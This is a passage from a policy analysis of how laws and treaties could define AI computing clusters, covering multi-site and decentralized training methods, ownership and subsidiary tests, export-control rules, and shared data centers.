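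Nobody has built the 23-site network, but companies have used the same method on a smaller scale. According to Epoch, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighboring data center buildings, and NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 also used several data centers, at distances the companies haven't disclosed. Microsoft built the fiber line between its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses for this purpose. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Any concentration limit written now will have to deal with linked campuses as soon as it takes effect.

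### Averaging after many steps

The best-known form of periodic averaging is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All the sites start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for an agreed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
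4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared starting copy, and begin the next round from there.

For M sites, the update starts from:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after the round)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after a round it falls to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average decrease is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. Its developers found that this produced much better models than simple averaging.

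If the sites exchange data once every 100 training steps instead of every step, traffic falls by a factor of 100. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Developers can reduce traffic further by rounding the weight changes to fewer bits or sending only the largest ones.

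The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient than ordinary training, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 study by Charles and others, estimates that using eight sites is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every eightfold increase in sites adds another factor of 1.5, a run with 10,000 sites (about 8^4.4) would need 1.5^4.4, or roughly six times, as much computation as a centralized one. This extrapolates far beyond eight sites, and Epoch itself calls it naive.

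### What developers have trained this way

In 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. It pooled chips on several continents (The Decoder, *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*). At its peak, the run used 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8 minutes exchanging results.

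In a larger run in March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). The run used up to 20 groups at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Anyone with enough hardware could join without approval. Software called Gauntlet tested the contributions, chose which ones to include and rewarded participants through a blockchain. Each group sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, in 2-bit form, and saved the rest for later rounds. As a result, the groups spent 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of computing, on internet connections of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up.

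Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the training data and methods differed. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that Covenant-72B "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another internet training project, scored only 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

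Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, using a method more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over those links. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. The newer system lets each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own pace. A separate program keeps the shared copy of the model, waits briefly for late learners, and then collects updates from those that are ready. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it loads the current model when it returns. The system divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronizes one piece at each step, so network traffic is steady instead of coming in bursts.

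*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. In its announcement, Google compared this with 27% for ordinary training, but the paper also tested a stronger version of ordinary training that can drop failed chips and keep going, which reached 58%.

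The models also scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1% against 64.4% in the announcement's comparison. This seems to contradict the 1.5-fold loss at eight sites. Google's new way of merging updates may have reduced the loss, or these averages may be too coarse to show it, because scores for ordinary training also varied by several tenths of a point from run to run. The experiments were also small. The largest model in the paper's scaling tests had 9 billion parameters, and Google hasn't published how much computation the 12-billion-parameter run took.

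Another method divides the model itself among the sites. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 consecutive parts in 2026 and ran three copies of each part on 48 single A100 chips in five US data centers. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would on chips in one place. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so the run tested the system but didn't produce a usable model.

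### The gap to the largest runs

A common rule of thumb converts a model's size and training text into FLOP. For each parameter and token, a chip performs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when it works out the corrections:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For INTELLECT-1, the rule gives 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22, the same figure Epoch reports. The table shows the rule's results for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B beside the legal thresholds.

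| Run or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 7 × 10^20 |
| *MIRI's draft treaty: approval needed above* | 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 |
| *MIRI's draft treaty: ban above* | 10^24 |
| *Executive Order 14110: report to the government above* | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's compute estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, is about 1,000 times the figure for Covenant-72B. The largest runs of 2026 have probably widened that gap. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts them at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, though that is an outsider's guess. Clark compares the roughly 160 chips used for Covenant-72B with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for leading models.

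In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the largest runs overall about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Recent evidence points to slower growth in decentralized runs. Covenant-72B came out about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, which was released in late 2024, and used roughly eight times as much computation. That is about fivefold growth a year. In November 2026, Epoch's *Trends in AI* still gave the same rate for the largest runs overall. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if both categories grew at the same rate, decentralized runs would never catch up.

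### How each test treats three arrangements

A multi-site training run can use one company's linked campuses, sites that several companies pool, or chips that volunteers contribute over the internet. The table shows whether the chips in such a run count as one cluster under each test.

| Test | One company's linked campuses | Several companies pooling sites | Volunteers over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
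| Common ownership | Together | Separate | Separate |
| Location | Separate, unless the rule covers connected sites | Separate | Separate |
| Network, above 100 or 300 Gbit/s | Together, if long-distance fiber qualifies | Only if the companies build fast links | Separate |
| Network, above 25 Gbit/s in total | Together | Depends on the links | Depends on the number of volunteers |
| Combined capacity | Needs another test | Needs another test | Needs another test |
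| Joint use | Together | Together | Together |

An ownership test works best for linked campuses. Alder's 80 chips count together whether it trains on them through a leased line, by periodic averaging or not at all, so a regulator doesn't need to know about the network. The test fails once the owners are unrelated. If three independent companies pool 40 H100s each to train one model, they use 120 chips, but none of them exceeds a limit of 50.

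A location test treats all of these arrangements as separate sites. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act might still count one company's campuses together, because it includes the words "otherwise connected". It wouldn't do the same for pooled sites, because it also has an ownership test.

Whether a group of sites meets a network test depends more on the training method than on who takes part. The fiber in Epoch's 23-site design is thousands of times faster than any threshold in these texts. But Google trained one model across four regions over links of at most 5 Gbit/s, so even a company that uses only its own data centers could train a model across them without meeting the American network tests.

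Google's model was small, however, and traffic grows with the number of parameters. A model with 671 billion parameters, 56 times as many, would need roughly 110 to 280 Gbit/s with the same method and step time. That is above the executive order's figure and just under the Commerce proposal's. Further compression would reduce the traffic, so a bandwidth threshold can't reliably separate training on one site from training on several.

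Under MIRI's network test, twenty groups with 500 Mbit/s connections, as in the Covenant-72B run, have a total bandwidth of 10 Gbit/s, which is below the treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. The treaty would still have covered the run because of its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Each participant's eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded that limit alone.

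A capacity test suits multi-site runs well once another test has set the cluster's boundary, because such runs can mix chips of different ages. Google researchers trained one model on two generations of the company's TPU chips and matched the quality of a fully synchronized run.

Governments can also regulate the training run instead of the hardware. The executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations applied wherever a model's chips were, and the treaty's ban above 10^24 also applies regardless of location. These thresholds don't need an aggregation rule, but enforcing them requires finding out which chips took part and for how long, which is harder when a run spans several sites.

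### The joint-use clause

The joint-use clause in MIRI's treaty (the last row of the table) covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together". It is the only wording in the five texts that covers all three arrangements, because it does not mention owners, distance or speed.

MIRI's drafters first expected the bandwidth limit to do much to stop unmonitored clusters from joining up to train a dangerous model. They also wanted a limit that ordinary people would never break by accident. They settled on 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Covenant-72B has since shown that developers can train a fairly large model over connections 50 times slower than that. The joint-use clause therefore has to cover more cases than the drafters planned.

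On paper, the joint-use clause covers training one model across several sites. MIRI points out that the treaty already prohibited this kind of unmonitored training, but adds that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector can apply a location test by counting the chips in a building, but to apply the joint-use clause she also has to show that those chips worked with others elsewhere. A group of chips below the limit is legal by itself, and its owner can deny any connection to the rest. She would need network records, the software on the machines, records of payments between the participants, or a witness.

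MIRI expects other parts of the treaty to supply much of this evidence. Governments would locate most existing AI chips at the start, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a large network, since it would involve tens of thousands of small sites and technicians to visit each one. MIRI also added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster to make such networks harder to hide. It based that change partly on a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested sizes.

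The clause would also need clearer wording, because the treaty doesn't define "workloads" and the word covers more than training. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, would be a covered cluster if its participants contributed more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips. So would 20 H100s in different cities that a company uses to answer users' questions, if software distributes the questions among them.

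Limiting the clause to chips that train the same model would exempt both, but reinforcement learning makes it unclear which chips count as training the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Most of the chips only produce attempts, which they can do over slow connections because they don't have to exchange results at every step. For INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect model, more than 800 nodes produced attempts, with about four times as much computing power as the nodes that adjusted the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that producing attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time. A clause that counted only the chips adjusting the model would miss most of the computing power in such a run. Drafters should therefore count every chip whose output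 is used to train the model.

The number of chips can also change from day to day. An average of 17 groups contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training, but at least 70 took part at some point. Google's researchers started some runs with 4 learners and temporarily raised the number to as many as 16 when spare chips became available. The treaty would have to specify whether to count the average, the peak or everyone who took part. The peak best suits a limit on concentration because it measures the most computing power that worked together at once. Counting every participant could add up chips that never ran at the same time.

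It's also unclear who would have to comply. A volunteer with one chip can't be expected to know how many others have joined, but the run's coordinator usually can. The treaty places its obligations on governments, so each country would have to specify in its own law who must comply. A duty on the coordinator would work for Prime Intellect, which approved its participants in advance. It would be harder to apply to a run like Covenant-72B, where anyone can join and software selects the contributions, although a company still designed that system and chose the model.

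### How soon location-based rules could fail

Epoch AI thinks it is technically feasible to do training runs at the scale of the largest ones over the internet, but unlikely that developers will gather enough chips to do so this decade. To estimate how large decentralized networks could become, it looked at the largest volunteer networks in other fields. Folding@home at its peak could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On this basis, Epoch thinks decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

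Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, were similarly unworried about companies training across several sites. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, even across multiple locations. Governments could monitor those companies through their chip purchases, and building large data centers or long fiber routes is hard to hide. However, Transformer notes that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large sites and fast fiber.

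Others expect distributed training to weaken limits on chip concentration sooner. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that new methods could let developers do frontier-scale training on scattered hardware instead of in large data centers. It recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and examining companies' accounts, as well as limiting the size of clusters. A reader commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional goes further, arguing that these advances weaken nearly every form of AI regulation that relies on controlling chips.

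Part of this disagreement is about who would do the training. Epoch's forecast concerns volunteers and small companies, who would have to persuade many people to contribute chips. The ICML paper is about a developer that deliberately spreads out its hardware and may already have the money to buy what it needs. An ownership test is more useful against a single developer than against volunteers, if regulators can find the chips.

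The size of the threshold matters at least as much. Epoch compares internet-based runs with the largest runs, which keep growing, but a legal limit stays fixed unless lawmakers change it. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the compute at which the executive order required reporting (10^26 operations). But it used about half the compute at which MIRI's treaty would ban a run, and almost 50 times the amount at which a run would need approval. A 100-day training run on a network as large as Folding@home at its peak would use about 20 times the ban threshold, but still far less compute than the largest commercial runs.

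Scher and colleagues deliberately set low thresholds because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Epoch concedes that decentralized projects limit which models governments can regulate through large data centers. A location test could therefore remain useful for several years in a rule about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but a rule that starts at 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP already needs something like the joint-use clause and a way to prove that scattered chips worked together.

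## Defining a cluster by common ownership, and chips held through subsidiaries

The main advantage of a common-ownership test is that inspectors can usually find out who owns a set of chips more easily than they can prove that the chips worked together. They can trace ownership through invoices, loan agreements and insurance policies.

Large companies often hold equipment through subsidiaries, joint ventures and special-purpose companies for ordinary reasons such as tax, borrowing and limiting liability. A drafter therefore has to specify when one company's chips count as another's.

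### Title, shares and control

Suppose Alder moves all 80 of its chips into two subsidiaries, 40 to each. It owns all of Alder North but sells 40% of Alder South's shares to an investment fund. Alder and Birch then set up a joint venture, Cedar, which buys 30 chips. Birch owns 55% of Cedar and Alder owns 45%, but their contract lets Alder appoint three of the five directors and run the machines. Birch keeps its original 20 chips. The law still regulates anyone above 50 H100-equivalents.

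Under a test of legal title, a chip belongs to the company that bought it. North and South have 40 each, Cedar has 30, Birch has 20 and Alder has none, so the law applies to none of them. An inspector can check title against a receipt, but Alder can avoid the limit by registering a new company.

Under a percentage test, a regulator adds a company's chips to those of any shareholder who owns more than a set percentage of its shares. If the threshold is 50%, Alder has 80 chips and is over the limit. Cedar's chips count toward Birch's total, which is then exactly 50 and just within the limit.

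A test of control in fact depends on who actually runs a company. US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. Alder has that power over North, South and Cedar, so its total under this test is 110 chips.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Investment fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | 0 | 20 | 0 |
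| Owners of 50% or more count every chip | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Owners of 10% or more count every chip | 110 | 50 | 40 |
| Each owner counts its share of the chips | 77.5 | 36.5 | 16 |
| Control in fact | 110 | 20 | 0 |

Counting by share is the only ownership-percentage rule that never counts a chip twice, but it works better for dividing profits than for measuring how many chips a company can use. If Alder runs Cedar, it can put all 30 of Cedar's chips on one training run, even though counting by share attributes only 13.5 of them to Alder. Alder could also sell 40% of every subsidiary and cut its total by 40% while keeping control of them all.

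Control is closest to what a concentration limit is meant to address, but it is the hardest to prove, because the evidence is in shareholder agreements, loan conditions and how the companies usually act. Joint control is also hard to classify. If Alder and Birch each appointed half of Cedar's directors, each could block the other and neither could direct Cedar alone. Counting Cedar's chips toward both companies is safer, because the two could agree at any time.

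Control can mean something narrower than control of a whole company. In 2018, EPA narrowed "common control" in air pollution law to one company's power to dictate decisions that affect another's compliance with the air rules. A chip law could similarly define control as the power to decide what the machines run.

### The Commerce Department's 50 percent rule

US export law has a detailed percentage test for ownership. The Entity List names foreign companies that American exporters need a special license to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extends those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more.

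The 50% rule replaced the "legally distinct" standard. Under that standard, a branch of a listed company faced the restrictions because it isn't a separate legal person, but a separately incorporated subsidiary didn't unless the government listed it by name. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives the example of a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS kept publishing new rules to add such subsidiaries, and concluded that listed companies could always create more. The old standard was in effect a legal-title test, so Alder's transfer to a subsidiary would have defeated it.

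The details of the new test matter, because a company near the line will arrange its shares around them:

- Holdings add up. If one listed company owns 30% of a foreign company and another owns 20%, the rule covers it. The two owners can even be on different lists, since the rule also applies to the government's list of military buyers and to some people under sanctions.
- Indirect holdings count one level at a time. If a listed company owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, the rule covers C, although the listed company's share of C works out at only 25%.
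- A 49% link breaks the chain. Suppose the listed company owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C. Its total share of C is 49% × 60% + 40%, or about 69%. C still escapes, because B does, and so B's 60% doesn't count.
- Control without enough shares doesn't trigger the rule. A listed company could fill every board seat and own 45%, as Alder nearly does at Cedar. BIS treats overlapping boards and large minority stakes as a "red flag" that obliges exporters to investigate further.

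The 49% example comes from the Treasury Department's interpretation of its sanctions rule. BIS modeled its own rule on that one, and Davis Polk expects BIS to interpret it the same way. A chip owner could use the structure in the example to own two thirds of a company without counting any of its chips.

A concentration limit couldn't copy the Affiliates Rule in full. Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) describes it as a "downward" rule, since restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not up to its own owners. If the government listed only North, the rule wouldn't touch Alder or South. That works for a blacklist, which starts from a named company. A regulator enforcing a chip limit starts from a building or a sales record, so it has to trace ownership up to the top company and then count all the chips held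 below it. The Affiliates Rule also leaves out American companies, as the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) points out, but a chip limit would have to include them.

Exporters must find out who owns a customer, and they are liable even for honest mistakes. If they can't establish the ownership percentage, they must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. BIS concedes that this takes more work than checking names against a list, especially when the companies are privately held. A chip limit would be somewhat easier to comply with, because it could put the duty on the chip owner, which generally knows its own shareholders. Regulators would have less information for checking the owner's answer, because in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their true owners to a federal register.

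The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it about six weeks later, in November, with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the pause matches a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports. BIS extended the pause last month and hasn't indicated whether it will change the rule. Until January 10, 2027, the restrictions again apply to subsidiaries of listed companies only if the list names them. The pause was diplomatic, so it isn't evidence that the test fails, but six weeks was too short to show that exporters could apply it.

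### Where the parent company has its headquarters

Export controls on AI chips already use a different ownership test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the buyer's own location doesn't matter. If Alder were a Chinese company, exporters would need a license to supply North with these chips even if North were in Singapore.

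The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used this test to ration AI chips worldwide. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), close allies had almost free access to American chips and embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, such as India and Poland, got a national cap stated in TPP. A company from one of those countries could get more than six times its country's cap if it won special approval. Approved companies from allied countries could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle country. Calculating that share required adding up a company's chips across the world, which made the rule a kind of ownership-based concentration limit.

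The framework never operated in full. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the new requirements. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded them, but the parent test remained in place.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November rule requires a license for chips going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s, to a company that fails the parent test. The capacity can come from one data center or several "linked" ones. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centers are separate sites sharing resources and workloads "as a unified whole". This joint-use clause is much like the one in MIRI's treaty, except that it is already law.

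Legal summaries describe the rule's ownership test differently. The National Law Review and WilmerHale refer to the headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies "owned or controlled by" people or entities in the listed countries. The difference could determine whether the rule covers a European company in which a Chinese investor holds a 30% stake and a veto. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of whether a data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from those countries, so the records cover more than where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

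The two summaries that agree on headquarters differ on how to add up sister companies. WilmerHale's summary describes BIS counting the access that restricted companies, in the plural, receive at a data center, while the National Law Review describes access for "a company". Suppose two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent each rent 700 H100s in the same building. Their combined use of about 22 million TPP exceeds the threshold, but each subsidiary's 11 million falls below it. A parent test identifies the parent company, but the law still has to require officials to add up the computing power used by all its subsidiaries.

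BIS also hasn't specified in its May guidance what percentage of ownership makes a company a "parent." This matters little for a wholly owned subsidiary, but a joint venture owned equally by an American and a Chinese company could have either one as its ultimate parent, and the rules treat the two differently.

Under the November rule, buyers with an American parent can receive chips without a license in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, if the supplier reports its sales monthly. The reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, the TPP and the number of chips. Regulators enforcing an ownership limit could use them to total TPP and chip counts by parent company.

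### A 10 percent line with an exemption

Futures regulators have dealt with split holdings for longer. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) caps the number of contracts that one trader may hold in markets such as wheat and crude oil, so that nobody can corner them. Its regulation on adding up positions, 17 CFR 150.4, generally requires traders to count all the positions in any account whose trading they control or in which they own 10% or more. It also treats two or more people acting under an agreement, even an unspoken one, as one person.

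A 10% line alone would add up many holdings that have nothing to do with each other, so the regulation exempts companies that run independently. An owner and the company it partly owns must meet several conditions:

- Neither knows the other's trading decisions.
- They use separately developed trading systems.
- They have written procedures that keep the two sides apart, and enforce them.
- They share no employees who control trading.
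- Neither can see the other's trades through a common risk management system.

The owner files a notice claiming the exemption, so regulators only need to establish a 10% stake, not control. The owner must then show that the two businesses are separate.

The same method would suit chips. The fund that owns 40% of South would initially be assigned 40 chips, and could rebut this by showing that it has no access to the machines, no say in which jobs they run and no staff in common. Birch might be able to do the same for Cedar, but Alder couldn't because it runs Cedar. The low threshold would also cause problems without an exemption, since big index fund managers hold stakes approaching 10% in several of the largest technology companies. Buying slightly more shares could make a pension investor responsible for the combined chips of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

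A chip law should offer the exemption only to owners below 50%. The futures rule is broader, since the CFTC has allowed even full owners to claim the exemption since 2016. Under that rule, Alder could keep North and South as separate businesses and count neither one's chips. Trading desks can stay separate for years because each has its own profits to make, but a parent with two 40-chip subsidiaries could put all 80 chips on the same model with one instruction.

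### Chips that a developer uses but doesn't own

Large AI developers increasingly finance hardware through special-purpose companies, each set up for a single deal. Lenders like them because the company's assets back the loan and other creditors have no competing claim on those assets. Press reports in October 2025 described a $20 billion plan of this kind for xAI (now SpaceXAI). A new company would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion from lenders, buy NVIDIA chips for Colossus 2, and lease them to xAI for five years. NVIDIA would supply up to $2 billion of the share capital. These terms come from press reports rather than published contracts, and the final holdings may differ.

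On these terms, no ownership test would count the chips toward xAI, their only user, unless it also holds shares. A test based on legal title would assign them to the special-purpose company. A 50% rule would assign them to whichever investor has a majority, or to nobody if none does. NVIDIA's $2 billion would be about 27% of the shares, so a 10% threshold would make NVIDIA count every chip it had helped to finance, even though it wouldn't choose what they run. A test based on control of the company would assign the chips to whoever manages it for the investors.

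At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, $20 billion would buy about 640,000 H100s, more than six times the executive order's threshold. Seven special-purpose companies with different investors could each buy about 91,000 and stay below the threshold. All seven could keep their chips in the same building and lease them to the same developer.

A law can count leased chips toward the company that has exclusive use of them for longer than, say, a year. Under a related test in American accounting rules, a company must include a special-purpose company in its own books, even if it owns no shares in it, when it directs the activities that matter most to that company's results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Borrowing that test unchanged would be risky, because bankers design deals to fall just outside it. A test based on who controls what the chips compute is simpler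 and harder to design around.

Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, looks similar but is structured differently. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture developing its Hyperion campus and Meta would own the other 20%. The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lasting equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. Meta leases the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend, and manages the construction and the property.

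The venture therefore doesn't affect a chip-ownership test, because Meta owns the chips it buys and installs at Hyperion. A test based on who owns the building would instead assign the campus to Blue Owl's funds, which train no models. Blue Owl funds have also invested in the Abilene, Texas, campus where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, so a 10% threshold applied to buildings could group a Meta site with one used by its competitor. The moratorium bill avoids this by covering a common "owner or operator", since Meta operates Hyperion. A limit on chips should test who owns the hardware and leave real estate to other rules.

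### What a transfer to a subsidiary changes under the other tests

Moving chips to a subsidiary on paper doesn't move them physically, so most tests that ignore owners are unaffected. The results still vary, mainly because the law has to name someone to comply:

- **Location.** The count for a building or campus stays the same. If the law counts only chips under common control within the area, as the moratorium bill does for data centers, the result depends on its definition of control.
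- **Network.** The same cables join the same machines. But the executive order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. If two subsidiaries each bought half of a linked cluster of 120,000 H100s, the cluster would qualify and neither company would possess all of it. The parent would be the obvious one to report, although the order didn't mention parents.
- **Combined capacity.** The transfer matters only if ownership sets the boundary.
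- **Joint use.** Chips that train one model count together whichever subsidiary has title. The parent usually coordinates the run, so it is the natural duty-holder.

SB 1047's instruction to disregard corporate formalities wouldn't have closed the gap in the network test, because a company whose cluster falls outside the definition hasn't violated anything. A short clause would do more by stating that a company possesses whatever its subsidiaries possess, and that the highest parent must comply when several related companies hold parts of one cluster.

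The definition also needs a clause on timing. Alder could sell South the day before an annual count and buy it back the day after, or hold an option to buy it at any time. Counting the highest total in the year would address the temporary sale. For the option, the law could treat the holder as if it had already acquired the shares.

### Scattered chips and strangers' chips

Ownership can determine who must comply, but it is a poor test of which chips form a cluster. A hospital group might have 60 hospitals, each with one H100 for reading scans. An ownership test with a limit of 50 chips would make the group a regulated cluster, even if no two of its chips had ever worked on the same job.

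The error is larger for the biggest companies. Companies such as Google and Microsoft own far more than 101,000 H100-equivalents, and they would need the same protection whether the chips were in one hall or in a hundred small sites answering users' questions. A ban on owning more than the executive order's threshold would limit the size of these businesses as well as their training runs. The error matters much less for a reporting rule, because a list of everything a company owns is useful to a regulator even if most of it is harmless.

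A test that traces ownership to the top would treat China's three big telecommunications companies and every other Chinese state company with AI chips as one holder, because the state ultimately owns them all. To avoid setting a single limit for a large part of a country's economy, a treaty would have to stop tracing at a level below the government, perhaps at the highest company with its own management.

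An ownership test can also miss a cluster, which is the more dangerous error because it lets a large training run escape the limit. No ownership percentage would catch three unrelated companies that pool 40 chips each to train one model. The futures regulation covers the equivalent case with its clause on people who act under an agreement. A chip law with the same clause would treat the three companies as one owner from the day they agreed to train a model together, before any of the chips had exchanged data. Such an agreement is easier to prove than joint use only when it is in writing.

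## Shared data centers and rented chips

Many AI developers rent chips that one company owns and keeps in a building owned by another. A law that counts chips toward the "owner" or "operator" of a data center has to specify which of these companies that is.

### Who is in the building

Up to six parties can have a role in one data center:

- The landlord owns the land and the building.
- The facility operator runs the power, cooling and security.
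- The chip owner has title to the hardware, and may be a special-purpose company with no staff.
- The cloud provider runs the servers and rents out time on them.
- The tenant leases space, which can be a whole building, a hall or a locked cage with a few racks.
- The end customer uses the computing power, or only a model that runs on it.

One company often fills several of these roles. At a site in East Wenatchee, Washington, Sabey Data Center Properties is both landlord and operator. According to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Notice of Construction Approval Order*, T-Mobile leases one building there. In the next building, Costco leases the northern part and the investment firm BlackRock the middle, while Sabey runs the southern part itself.

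The most important distinction for a chip limit is between colocation and cloud rental. In colocation, tenants rent space, power and cooling, and decide how many of their own chips to install. In cloud rental, customers log in remotely to chips that the provider owns or leases, and decide only what to run on them. The two often overlap, because a cloud provider can itself be a colocation tenant. Cloud customers can also rent a fraction of a chip, since NVIDIA lets operators divide one H100 among up to seven users.

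### Whose cluster it is

The executive order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. In colocation, this means the tenant, since the landlord has no right to use the machines in a locked cage. In cloud rental, it means the provider, and whether the customer also "possesses" the chips depends on the contract. American commercial law defines a lease as a transfer of the right to possess and use goods, so a developer that leases a whole cluster for five years, as xAI planned to do at Colossus 2, would probably possess it, but someone who rents access by the hour wouldn't. A one-year contract that reserves 20,000 chips for one customer, on machines the provider still runs, is harder to classify.

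The Commerce proposal used nearly the same words. In the Federal Register, the department said it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop powerful models. A developer that rented all its computing would have had to report its models but not a cluster, because it owned no hardware. The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", according to AGORA's copy of the proposed regulation, so if a foreign customer rented from abroad, only its American provider would have had to file.

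Under the proposal, a company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent in seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. This suits shared buildings well, because a tenant couldn't have left the register by ending a lease for a month.

SB 1047 put its customer-checking duty on "a person that operates a computing cluster" but didn't define "operates". A committee analysis for the California Assembly calls the duty "know your customer", the name banks use for checking who their clients are. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required operators to log the IP addresses a customer connected from and the date and time of each access. It also required them to repeat their checks each time a customer came back for enough computing power to train a covered model.

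The duty had two gaps. The first was that it applied only to operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second. A provider with 40,000 H100s has about 4 × 10^19, so it wouldn't have had to ask its customers anything. At 30% utilization, one customer using all 40,000 could reach 10^26 operations, the bill's initial threshold for a covered model, in about 97 days. The second was colocation, where a tenant runs its own servers and buys electricity from the landlord rather than computing, so probably nobody would have had to identify it. In both cases, the bill's separate duties on developers would still have applied if the model also met the bill's cost test.

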